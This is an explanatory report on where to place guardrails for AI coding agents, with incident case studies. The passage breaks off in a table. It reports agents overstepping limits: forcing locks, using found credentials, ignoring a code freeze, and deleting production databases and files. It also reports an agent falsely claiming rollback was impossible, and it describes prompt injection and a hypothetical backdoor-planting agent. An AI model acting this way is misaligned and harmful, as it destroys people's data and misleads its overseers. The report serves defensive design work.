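# Guardrails for AI agents that act on software systems: where to place them and how to keep room for experiments

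## What agents do on software systems, and what limits cost

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a shell (the window where programmers type commands), a file editor or a cloud service, and reading the results. Software companies use agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to edit code, run commands, change databases and release new versions of their products. Because these agents act on live systems, one wrong command can destroy data within seconds. The people responsible for an agent therefore set guardrails, which are limits on what it is allowed or able to do. Some guardrails are written instructions, and others are technical barriers that work regardless of what the model outputs. Both kinds slow work down and leave some of it undone.

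Anthropic and OpenAI supply much of the published data on agents in daily use, and both gain when customers give agents more freedom. Independent tests use staged tasks instead of real work.

### From a request to a changed system

A developer might ask an agent to "fix the login error in staging". Staging is a copy of the system where a company tests changes before its users get them. The request goes first to the harness, the program that carries out the model's tool calls and can refuse them. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps for OpenAI's product. The harness adds standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask permission, and the name of the current folder. It then sends the request and these additions to the model as a single prompt.

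The model can return either a final message for the developer or a tool call, which requests one action. Here the first call might search the code for the word "login". The harness runs the search, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Later calls might open a file, edit a line and run the tests. The loop ends when the model returns a message instead of another call, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls before then. The developer wrote six words and chose none of these steps. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* advises users to work this way, describing the goal and letting the agent choose the files and commands.

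The model only produces text, which the harness turns into actions. A limit can therefore be written into the text the model reads or placed between the model's output and the system. Written limits usually go in a rules file, a text file in the code repository that contains instructions for agents and is often named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. A gate is a check outside the model that an action must pass before it takes effect, such as a harness setting that refuses every delete command. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code enforces permission rules, while prompts and rules files influence only what the model attempts.

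Written rules vary in how much they influence agents. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) put three models into simulated coding sessions where the file they needed to edit was locked. All three usually forced the lock or found a way round it. When Lim and Neo added a ban on this to a rules file, two of the models stopped, but the third still did it sometimes.

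Gates also have gaps. According to Bolin, the sandbox in Codex (an isolated environment that keeps an agent's actions away from anything of lasting value) covers only the shell that OpenAI supplies. Tools that a user connects from elsewhere must enforce their own guardrails. An agent that cannot access a database from the shell may therefore still be able to empty it through a database connector.

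### Environments and credentials

Once the tests pass, the login fix has to leave the developer's machine. Most teams keep several environments, which GitHub's *Deployment environments* describes as targets for a release. Programmers write and try out code in development, often on their own laptops. The code then moves to staging and finally to production, the live system and data that real users depend on.

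Mistakes get harder to reverse further along that route. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the developer can undo the edit. Anthropic warns that Claude Code cannot do the same for remote databases, connected services or deployments, so its undo function stops working at about the point where the login job reaches staging.

An agent asked to work in staging can still reach production if its credentials allow it. A credential is a key, token or password that gives its holder access to a system, and its scope is what it permits. Railway's *Public API*, the documentation of a software hosting company, describes three tokens with different scopes. The last column shows what would happen with each token if an agent sent a staging command to production by mistake.

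| Token | What it reaches | Result of the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything its owner can reach, in every workspace | The command runs |
| Workspace token | Everything in one workspace | The command runs if production is in that workspace |
| Project token for staging | One environment of one project | Railway refuses the command |

Railway tells users to choose the narrowest token that does the job. Developers can easily give an agent broader access by accident, because an agent on a developer's laptop can run any command the developer could. If the developer is logged in to production, the agent may have access to production too. One way to avoid this is to store credentials with a GitHub environment. As GitHub's *Deployments and environments* explains, GitHub releases these credentials only to jobs that target that environment. If the team also requires a reviewer, the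 job gets no credentials until the reviewer approves.

### Four reasons for a dangerous action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: overeagerness, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model. The login job can go wrong for any of these reasons.

An overeager action serves the user's goal but exceeds what the user authorised. For example, if the release to staging fails because the developer's token has expired, the agent might search the machine, find a colleague's token and use it. Anthropic's internal incident log contains a similar case, in which an agent failed to log in partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other tokens. Lim and Neo simulated a situation almost identical to the staging example and found that models used the colleague's credential in 1% to 6% of runs, depending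 on the model. In some runs the model never found the credential, so the rate among runs where it did was probably higher.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a problem of authorisation. It defines an action as overeager if the prompt does not authorise it, explicitly or by implication, and it either changes something or reads from a sensitive place such as a folder of keys. One test has an agent tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and the fifth looks like a leftover but holds the only copy of the production credentials. Three of four agent products deleted that file.

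Over about 7,500 runs, the three products that let the agent proceed by default overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of cases, depending on the model. OpenHands, whose harness stops to ask, did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across harnesses, which suggests that choosing a careful model does not make up for a permissive harness. The researchers designed these tasks to tempt agents to overstep, so the percentages don't show how often agents do so in ordinary use.

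The blast radius limits the harm from an honest mistake. It is the most damage that an action, or an agent with given access, could do. Suppose the agent, trying to reproduce the login error, clears a table of user sessions because it assumes the table holds test data. If staging and production share that table, every customer has to log in again. Even a routine request can lead to such a mistake. In another case from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job whose name looked closest, which could have been someone else's.

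In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads to divert it from its user's task. For example, a bug report about the login error might end with a line asking the reader to send the configuration file to an outside address "for validation". The harness adds the report's text to the same prompt as the developer's request, and the model has to work out which of the two to follow.

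A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. In a hypothetical example, an agent repairing the login code adds a hidden account that would let it back in later. Anthropic wrote in early 2026 that it did not currently see this in practice, though it checks every model for it before release. Anthropic was judging its own product, and this reason has the least public evidence of the four.

The distinction matters more for some guardrails than for others. Clearer wording can reduce overeagerness. When Qu and colleagues stated the permitted scope in the prompt, Claude Code's overeagerness rate on matched tasks fell from 17.1% to zero. Wording is weaker protection against an attacker who can also add text to the prompt. With a project token for staging, a production command fails regardless of why the agent sent it.

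### Usefulness against blast radius

An agent that can read the code but not run anything can only suggest a fix for a login error. If it can run the tests, it can check the fix. With a staging credential it can confirm that login works again, and with a production credential it could deploy the fix while the team sleeps. Each added permission makes the agent more useful but also increases the damage its worst mistake could do.

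Companies have been quickly giving agents more access. In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* stated that a year earlier the company would have refused outright to give its model Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access was now routine, and Anthropic said it made its developers more productive. Anthropic justifies this by splitting risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. By its account, better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, while the potential damage keeps growing with the agent's abilities and access.

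Expected losses can rise even as destructive actions become less likely. In a hypothetical case, if the chance of a destructive action falls from one task in 1,000 to one in 10,000, but the team grants access to something 100 times more valuable, the expected loss per task rises tenfold. Averages also hide the worst case. A company that can survive many broken staging sites may not survive losing its only customer database. Greater capability also doesn't simply make destructive actions less likely, since Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer errors but are better at finding ways round restrictions. Anthropic has an interest in wide adoption, but it held back one model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 because it judged the blast radius too high.

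Refusing access also has drawbacks, and delay is the easiest to see. GitHub lets a team hold a release until a named reviewer approves it, or delay it by between one minute and 30 days. If the only reviewer has gone home, a login fix that took the agent ten minutes doesn't reach users until the next morning.

Guardrails also sometimes stop actions that are harmless and wanted, which are called false blocks. Anthropic measured these for its approval classifier, a model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. The test used 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's own staff and 52 real overeager actions. A quick first check, tuned to block when in doubt, stopped 8.5% of the ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of the overeager actions. Adding a slower second check of the flagged calls cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, a tradeoff Anthropic accepted. At 0.4%, an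 agent meets a false block about once in 250 calls, and Anthropic says this usually leads to one retry. The 17% is less certain, because with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be 10% or 30%.

It is harder to say how all this affects a team's output. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business customers who use the classifier ship about 25% more pull requests (bundles of proposed code changes). Anthropic does not say how it chose the comparison group, and enthusiastic users may both adopt new features early and write more code. The announcement also says that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a blocked action, and presents this as proof that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. The figure cannot show that, because it counts both prevented harm and false blocks. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*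 includes a more modest and more believable complaint from a manager at the health company Garner Health, who describes the tedium of keeping lists of approved commands by hand and watching the harness reject combinations of them.

Guardrails can keep developers from trying experiments. A developer might have let the agent rebuild the login page in three different ways and compared the results. If every attempt needs a request to another team, the developer asks for only one. The logs won't show the two versions the developer didn't try, so a company that judges its guardrails only by its logs will underestimate how much they limit experiments.

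### Supervising the agent or containing it

Anthropic describes two ways to limit the damage an agent can do. The first is supervision, in which a person or an approval classifier checks the agent's actions and stops the bad ones. A common form is the approval prompt, a request for a person to allow or refuse one action before it runs. The second is containment, which restricts what the agent is able to do. Sandboxes and narrow credentials do this, as do egress controls, which limit the outside addresses a program may contact and what it may send them. Teaching slides from UT Austin summarize containment as "What can it touch?" and supervision as "When must it ask?"

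Under supervision, the agent on the login job might hold a token for both staging and production and ask for approval before each database change. Safety then depends on the developer noticing the wrong database name in a prompt, and developers read prompts less carefully as the number grows. Under containment, the agent has only the staging token, so production is safe even if the developer misses the mistake.

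Containment is blunter, though. It doesn't distinguish good actions from bad ones, so a read-only credential blocks a needed database repair as well as a deletion. It also doesn't protect staging itself, which the agent can still damage, and someone has to configure the sandbox for each new thing the agent needs. But Anthropic points out that a company can let an agent with read-only database access work in far more places than one that writes to production. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, approval prompts fell by 84%. This is Anthropic's own figure, and it measures interruptions, not accidents, but it shows that a sandbox can reduce the time people spend supervising an agent.

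Anthropic advises containing the agent first and then working on the model's behaviour. This leaves supervision for cases where the agent needs real access and the right answer depends on what the user meant.

### The order of the decisions

A team that is about to give an agent access can start by studying failures elsewhere, including the deletion of live databases, to see which safeguards people wrongly trusted. It can then sort its own agent's actions by the harm each could do and the chance of reversing it, and decide whether each limit belongs in the rules file, the harness, the credential or the system that receives the command. The team sets up a sandbox before it grants production access, since an experiment that can run in a sandbox needs no production credential. It sets approvals after both, because it must know what the agent can reach before it can tell which actions deserve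 a person's attention. Next it needs a way to release the agent's work in small steps and undo what fails. Last, the team decides how tight to set the limits, and it revisits that decision as incidents and false blocks accumulate.

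## What went wrong when agents reached production

Most public accounts of agents destroying live data come from the people who lost it or from companies whose products played a part. Both have a stake in who is blamed, and their accounts differ most on that point. They agree more often on what the agent did and what it could access.

### A code freeze that nothing enforced

In July 2025 Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs code for users, deleted the database of an app that Jason Lemkin had been building for nine days. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a conference and community business for software companies. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles.

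Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. He told the agent to observe it and, by SaaStr's count, repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. Replit had no setting to enforce the freeze, and the agent kept changing code. When some of its database queries returned no results, it ran commands that destroyed live records.

Replit used a single database for previews, testing and live use, which SaaStr admits it had never suspected. The damage would have been small if the agent had been working on a copy. Replit began separating the databases within days.

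The agent's messages also nearly kept Lemkin from recovering the data. The agent wrote that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, would not work. But Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data himself. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback that included database changes, though according to SaaStr, the agent had no access to that documentation.

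The Stack doubted that the incident deserved the attention it got. Lemkin never published his prompts or the full sequence of events, and "production" is an overstatement for a project a few days old. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and called this unacceptable.

### One token and nine seconds

PocketOS sells software that car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described what followed in a post the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

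The agent came across a credential that did not match. It searched for a token for Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent Railway one command, which deleted a production volume, the storage that holds a database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's backups of the volume also disappeared from view.

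Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could delete a database. He blamed Railway for giving every token full permissions. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but that Railway had not made the choice obvious. Crane's complaint still partly holds. A staging token would have prevented the deletion, but the domains he managed were probably production ones. A project token for production doesn't limit which commands work there, so it could still have deleted the volume.

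Two other limits failed. The agent did not follow the safety rules in Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own rules file. Railway also had a 48-hour delay on deletions that could have saved the data, but it applied only to deletions ordered in the dashboard. Those ordered through the API, the interface that programs use to send commands, took effect at once. Railway has since added the delay to the API.

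Accounts differ on the outcome because Crane published his before he knew how the incident would end. About 30 hours after the deletion, his newest usable backup was three months old, and Railway could not tell him whether it could recover anything more. Customers had spent a Saturday morning meeting drivers whose bookings they could not see. Crane was helping them rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

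Railway recovered the data. On 27 April Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had told him so, in a message that Tom's Hardware reproduced. Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was running again "with all their data". He said the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps offsite copies in case of disaster. But Railway's documentation, as Crane quoted it, warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, so for about three days Crane had good reason to think the data was gone.

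### Test environments connected to live data

The agents in the next two cases were trying to work on something disposable. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) reports that on 28 July 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 5 emptied the live database that Supabase, a hosting company, held for a developer's personal project. *What Happens When You Let an AI Touch Production* (2026) says the developer had given the agent broad access to the database and told it to run whatever commands it needed to fix problems in the project's structure and content.

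The agent used Prisma, a tool that changes a database's structure through scripts called migrations. To plan a new migration, older versions of Prisma replay all the earlier ones in a scratch copy called a shadow database. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) explains that Prisma wipes this copy at the start of every run without asking. Prisma usually creates the copy itself, but hosting companies often forbid that, and then the user has to give it the address of a database to use instead. The agent gave it the production database's address, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables.

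Prisma's documentation warned against using the real database as the shadow. Prisma had also added a block in version 6.15 that stops an agent from running the most destructive commands until a person consents. It's unclear whether this developer had that version, or whether the block would have helped. The command, `prisma migrate diff`, compares two versions of a database's structure and sounds harmless, but the address the agent gave it made it dangerous.

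The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content, according to the AI Incident Database. Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that backups saved only part of it.

In September 2026, another developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer has since removed the post, so the claim is hard to verify and now relies on press summaries such as TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*.

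A developer wanted an agent to repair software that analyses historical stock-option data, and told it to copy the files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of eleven jobs went well, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. The eleventh involved rebuilding a test copy of the project. The old copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to another location on the computer, in this case the live files. The cleanup of the old copy followed the junctions and deleted about 55,550 files, of which only about 7,300 should have been deleted.

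It also destroyed the stored contents in the project's Git repository, the record of past versions that would normally restore lost files. Git could still list thousands of file names but could not recover their contents. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi* noted that Claude Code's undo function couldn't restore the files either, because it doesn't cover files deleted by shell commands. Reddit users faulted the developer for keeping no copy on another machine.

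Shared infrastructure can similarly connect a new project to live data. In March 2026, Alexey Grigorev had Claude Code build a website on infrastructure shared with his course platform, DataTalks.Club. The agent mistakenly created duplicates and, while trying to delete them, also deleted the platform's production database, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. The cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS) restored the database within 24 hours.

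### Amazon and TV4 dispute the agent's role

In February 2026 the Financial Times linked an interruption at AWS to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. According to The Decoder, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make changes in mid-December 2025. They said Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* quotes one source as saying the engineers let the agent work "without intervention".

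Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, blaming user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on). The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend, in one of AWS's 39 regions. That region was in China, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. Amazon said no customer had contacted it about the interruption, and it afterwards made peer review mandatory for production access.

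In its rebuttal, Amazon disputes the cause and scale of the incident but leaves much of the story uncontested. It calls the interruption brief without giving its length, and it neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted the environment. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. So either someone approved the change or someone had turned that default off. Both would be human errors, but they call for different remedies.

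Amazon also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". According to Gizmodo's summary of the Financial Times report, the other incident did not affect any customer-facing AWS service, so Amazon's denial and the report may both be accurate.

The most serious case reported since then is supported by even less evidence. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a television show, *The Challenge Sverige*. The production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server shortly before the files vanished, according to Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*. The backup system had also failed. The raw footage survived, so editors can re-edit the season, but the broadcaster, TV4, moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

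*Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that TV4 investigated and blamed "the human factor" rather than AI. That could mean that a person deleted the files or that a person gave an agent too much access. Nobody has said publicly what the agent's job was.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Task | What the agent could reach | Limit that failed | Loss | Recovery |
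|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Build an app | One database for testing and live use | Code freeze given as an instruction | About 2,400 records | Yes |
| Kiro, December 2025 (cause disputed) | Resolve an issue in a cost-reporting service | Everything an overly broad role allowed | The role's permissions | One service in one region, reportedly for 13 hours | Service restored |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Routine work in staging | A whole Railway account, through a stray token | Written rules, and a deletion delay that did not cover the API | Production database | Yes, after about three days |
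| Supabase and Prisma, July 2026 | Repair a project's structure and content | The production database | A warning in the documentation | 22 tables | Most content |
| 48,218 files, September 2026 | Repair copies of files | Live files, through 614 junctions | Instruction to leave originals alone | Files and Git contents | None reported |
| TV4, October 2026 (cause disputed) | Not public | A production server | Not public | A finished television season | Raw footage only |

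The losses were hard to predict from the tasks. In the cases with a known task, nobody had asked the agent to delete live data, and the PocketOS task wasn't supposed to involve production at all. The victims also recovered different amounts of data. Railway held copies that the agent's command did not destroy, whereas the Git contents were on the same computer as the files they were supposed to protect.

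### What an agent's "confession" can establish

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It answered that it had guessed instead of checking, had run a destructive action without being asked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presented this answer as the agent "on the record". Other agents have produced similar text, including Replit's, which wrote that it "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware.

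An agent's explanation after an incident is weak evidence of why it acted. The model can read its earlier commands in the conversation, so it can often list correctly what it ran. It has no comparable record of the computation that selected those commands, so the reason it gives is new text that may not match that computation. An angry question after a disaster also tends to prompt an apology.

In the PocketOS case, the agent's confession quotes a rule that forbids destructive Git commands, such as overwriting shared history, but does not mention databases. The confession gives the impression that the agent broke a clear rule, when the rule might have had a gap. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised caution about the details because some of them came from the chatbot.

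The Replit case is a stronger warning because the agent that claimed to have panicked also claimed, falsely, that rollback was impossible. @IT's later article *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」* gives a different reason for the same deletion, saying the agent inferred that recreating the tables was the "cleanest fix". No published log shows which explanation is closer to the truth.

Much of the PocketOS case is clear without the agent's confession. The command shows what the agent deleted and which token it used, and Crane knows what he had asked for. That is enough to call the deletion overeager. The agent also wrote that it had mistaken a production volume for a staging one, but that remains a guess.

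Investigating several cases can get closer to a cause than investigating one. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated reports that its model GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. According to OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), the deletions most commonly happened when users had given Codex full access with no sandbox and no automatic review. The model would try to redefine `$HOME`, the setting that holds the location of a user's personal folder, to point to a temporary folder. It would then delete the user's real personal folder by mistake. OpenAI was investigating its own product, but other people can reproduce the conditions it described.

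An agent's report can still alert people to damage. In November 2026, Claude left law professor William Baude a note listing the syllabus and lecture notes it had accidentally deleted, and he recovered them through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. Baude could check the list against his folders, but he had no similar way to check the agent's claim that it had been careless.

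### Why the incidents give no failure rate

Calculating a failure rate requires a count of all the runs, including the safe ones. Suppose ten agents destroyed a production database in a year. The news coverage would look the same whether agents had carried out 100,000 database tasks that year or ten million, but the failure rate would be one in 10,000 in the first case and one in a million in the second.

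The count of failures is also unreliable. A founder who loses three months of bookings may post about it, but a company that restores a table in five minutes probably won't. Rumours can inflate the count. When outages hit Microsoft 365, several large companies and US government agencies within six days in November 2026, people on social media blamed rogue AI, but the usual cause was failed system upgrades, according to Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days*.

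Comparisons between products have the same weakness. Claude models appear in most of the cases above, which could mean that they are more dangerous, that more programmers use them, or that their users post more. Other companies' models have prompted similar reports. One user wrote in a *Critical Bug Report* that Google's Antigravity, running Gemini 3.1 Pro, had wiped an entire Supabase database. Nobody appears to have verified this, and the explanation in the report came from the agent. Sottiaux mentioned a "handful of reports" about GPT-5.6 but didn't give the number of sessions, so the remark doesn't show that such deletions are rare.

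Anthropic has usage data, so it could count safe runs as well as failures. @IT reports that Anthropic compared users who approved each action by hand with users of its approval classifier. It looked for harmful actions that users had not requested and that were at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. The figures were 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% with the classifier, but the article doesn't make clear what these are percentages of. If the base were all sessions, one manual session in 16 would have damaged a live system, which is hard to believe, so a narrower, preselected group seems more likely. Anthropic was also evaluating a feature it promotes.

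The incidents are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens. One case showed that a token made for web domains could delete a production volume. Any Railway customer with a similar token had reason to act, even if such deletions were rare.

### Old access errors or a new kind of failure

Amazon says the Kiro interruption was an ordinary access error, "the same issue that could occur with any developer tool" or a manual action. According to Gizmodo, the company also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. Madden argues more broadly that when agents wipe databases, they reveal "tool failures" in database software, because for decades the tools have let users destroy data with a single command, and the users have been blamed for it.

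There are good reasons for this view. A person could have deleted the same volume with Crane's token, or lost the same tables by pasting the wrong address into Prisma. Long before agents existed, administrators knew how to separate databases, limit what credentials could do and keep backups elsewhere.

Abdelwahab accepts that Railway's API needed fixing but argues that agents add risks of their own. He writes that a person who runs a command knows why, whereas an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift. An agent may also delete a volume without recognizing that a business depends on it. After a mistake, people tend to stop and ask for help, while agents tend to carry on and can make things worse. Abdelwahab offers no measurements for these claims, and the agent in the 48,000-file case did stop and report what it had done.

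Madden's own evidence also suggests that agents respond to warnings differently from people. Database tools often stop a dangerous command with a warning that names the option to override it. In one case he cites, an agent working on a single schema field dropped 87 tables in a production database. He attributes this to agents following the override in the error text. Such a warning, like Lemkin's code freeze, relies on the reader to hesitate.

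All these companies have something to sell. Amazon sells Kiro, Railway sells hosting and wants agents to use it, and Madden's article promotes a new version of Prisma that removes the shadow database. Crane, who had contacted lawyers, blamed Cursor and Railway at length and said much less about why a powerful token was stored in one of his own files.

One way to test the two views is to ask whether a person with the same access would probably have done the same thing. In the Supabase case a person may well have, since two database addresses are easy to confuse. A person's cleanup script could also have followed the 614 junctions. But in the PocketOS case, few engineers who met a mismatched credential in staging would have searched unrelated files for another token and used it to delete a volume. Few would have deleted a whole environment to resolve an issue in a cost-reporting service either,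 as the agent did if the Financial Times' sources are right.

Agents also change who runs these systems. Abdelwahab notes that many people now come to Railway through an agent, and that their experience varies much more than that of the engineers it was built for. Lemkin was building without a developer, and a database engineer might have asked on the first day whether testing and live use shared a database. It is fair to call this kind of oversight "user error", but more people are now in a position to make it because of agents.

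The access-error view is therefore better for deciding what a team should fix first, because permissions and backups determine how much an agent can destroy. It is less useful for judging how likely an accident is, because an excessive permission may go years without causing harm if nobody has a reason to use it. Crane's token was dangerous from the day he created it, but it did no damage to the database until an agent used it while looking for a way past an unrelated problem.

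## Sorting an agent's actions and choosing where each limit sits

A list of an agent's possible actions has to start from what the agent can access, not from its task. For every tool, credential and folder the agent can reach, someone writes down what a careless person could do with it, including things nobody plans to request. If Crane, the founder of PocketOS, had listed his agent's possible actions by thinking about its task, he would have left out deleting the database.

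An agent's actions are easier to list by effect than by command, because an agent with a shell can write and run new programs, so a list of commands would never be complete. The effect "delete a storage volume in staging" covers a typed command, a script and a direct request to the hosting company. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), which sorts actions by reversibility and impact, warns that coarse categories block safe actions while very fine ones become a burden to maintain. For example, "use the database" is too coarse because it covers both running a test query and dropping a table. Entries that would get the same treatment everywhere can be merged.

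### Five questions and four treatments

The team asks the same questions about each action:

1. Can the team undo it? A backup counts only if someone has restored data from it.
2. How far does it reach? The answer is the worst case, including what happens if the agent repeats the action hundreds of times.
3. Who owns the target? It may belong to the person who set the task, to a colleague or to a customer.
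4. Does anything leave the organisation? Data, messages and money all count.
5. Does it alter the guardrails? Changes to permission settings, logs and credentials do.

The answers place each action in one of four categories. A free action runs without a check. An action that is free with a record runs at once but leaves an entry in a log that the agent cannot edit. A gated action must first pass a gate, which may be a person or an automatic test. The agent has no means of carrying out an unavailable action. *ElephantBroker* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, uses a similar four-step scale.

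The strictest limit is to make an action unavailable to the agent. This should apply to any action that alters the guardrails, since it could remove all the other limits, and to any action that the team can't undo and whose worst result is more than the organisation could bear. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that monitoring and recovery cannot be enough for such harm, because monitoring detects the loss after it has happened and recovery is impossible. It calls for a permission the agent cannot hold, or a separate route that involves no agent and has its own authorisation.

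Of the remaining actions, the team gates any that it can't fully undo, that affect something another person owns, or that send something outside. The agent can take all other actions freely, but it must record any that someone would need to know about to reverse.

The same action can have different limits in different environments. *ElephantBroker* lets a coding agent change code freely in development but requires approval in production, and it forbids financial transactions everywhere. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) recommends tying each authorisation to an object, a purpose and a duration, so that an agent allowed to delete one test volume this afternoon doesn't gain standing permission to delete volumes.

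### Ten actions

The table sorts ten actions for an agent that works on a small software company's login code. A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository, and a schema is a database's structure.

| Action | Can the team undo it? | Reach and owner | Leaves the organisation or alters guardrails? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file on the agent's own branch | Yes, through version control | One branch, used only by the agent | No | Free |
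| Install a package | The installation, but not everything its code did | The machine it runs on | Its code may send data out | Free with a record if the project already lists it, otherwise gated |
| Force-push to a shared branch | Only if someone still has the lost work | Colleagues on that branch | No | Gated |
| Migrate the production schema | The structure, but dropped data only from a backup | Every user | No | Gated |
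| Query customers' personal data | No | The customers concerned | Usually, because the model's provider receives the results | Gated |
| Email customers | No | The customers concerned | Yes | Drafting free, sending gated |
| Rent processors | The rental, but not the bill | The company's budget | Money leaves | Gated by an automatic spending cap |
| Release to production | Usually, for code | Every user | Possibly | Gated |
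| Delete a "staging" volume shared with production | Only from a separate backup | Every user | No | Unavailable |
| Edit the agent's own permission settings | Yes, but the agent may act on them first | Everything the agent can reach | Alters guardrails | Unavailable |

Anthropic's defaults for its approval classifier are partly similar. Edits inside the project folder skip the classifier because the developer can review them in version control. The defaults also allow the agent to install packages the project already lists and to push to the branch it is working on. They block force-pushes over existing history, production releases and changes to the agent's own permissions. Anthropic blocks these actions even though it has a commercial reason to leave routine coding free, since it wants its product to interrupt people rarely.

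### Hard cases

A force-push replaces the history on the shared server with the agent's version and drops any work that colleagues have added in the meantime. On a branch that only the agent uses, this harms nobody. The command looks almost the same in both cases, so the limit depends on who owns the branch. Vague requests make this harder. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions its classifier had let through, the classifier had usually identified the danger but overestimated what the user had consented to. In one example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" without mentioning force-pushing.

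Installing a package brings in code written by strangers, and some of it can run during installation with all of the agent's access, even though the install looks like a small local change. Someone on the team has at least chosen the packages that the project already lists.

A migration that adds an empty column is easy to reverse, while one that deletes a column destroys the data in it. A team that runs many migrations may want to split this entry in two and let the reversible kind through an automatic gate. On a scratch copy of the database, the agent can run both kinds freely.

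A query for personal data changes nothing in the database, but it usually sends the data to another company's servers, because the harness adds the results to the next prompt. A team that sorts actions only by whether they can be undone will miss this and allow such queries without limits. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a security framework for agents that manage servers, places the model provider outside its trusted zone. For most debugging, a copy of the database with invented names and addresses would work just as well, and the agent could query it freely.

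An agent can't reliably undo a sent email. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving a copy of the system's state before every destructive action, but concedes that this does not work for sent messages or for requests to other companies' services. It recommends that a person approve these messages and requests before they go out. Separating drafting from sending keeps most of the agent's freedom, since it can draft twenty versions of an email before anyone has to approve one.

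A rented processor is cheap and easy to switch off, but an agent stuck in a loop might rent hundreds. No single request would look alarming, so the limit has to apply to the total. A spending cap does this and lets the agent experiment freely within the budget.

The "staging" volume is dangerous because its name could lead an agent to mistake a shared resource for a test one, which Anthropic describes as a typical honest mistake. The team should classify the volume by which systems use it, and treat it as production until someone has checked. A better remedy is to give staging its own volume, which an agent could safely delete without a limit.

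Some harm comes from a sequence of acceptable steps. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a credentials file, encodes the contents and posts them to a website. For such cases, Podala Narasimha adopts the rule that a session should not combine all three of untrusted input, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to communicate outside or change things, unless a person approves. An agent that reads bug reports from the public and can query customer records should therefore have no open route to the internet. The team can find these combinations only by looking at the whole list of the agent's actions.

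### Seven places for a limit

A treatment has no effect until something carries it out. The table lists seven places to put a limit, starting with the one closest to the model.

| Place | What it checks | What it misses | Depends on the model's compliance? | Cost to experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
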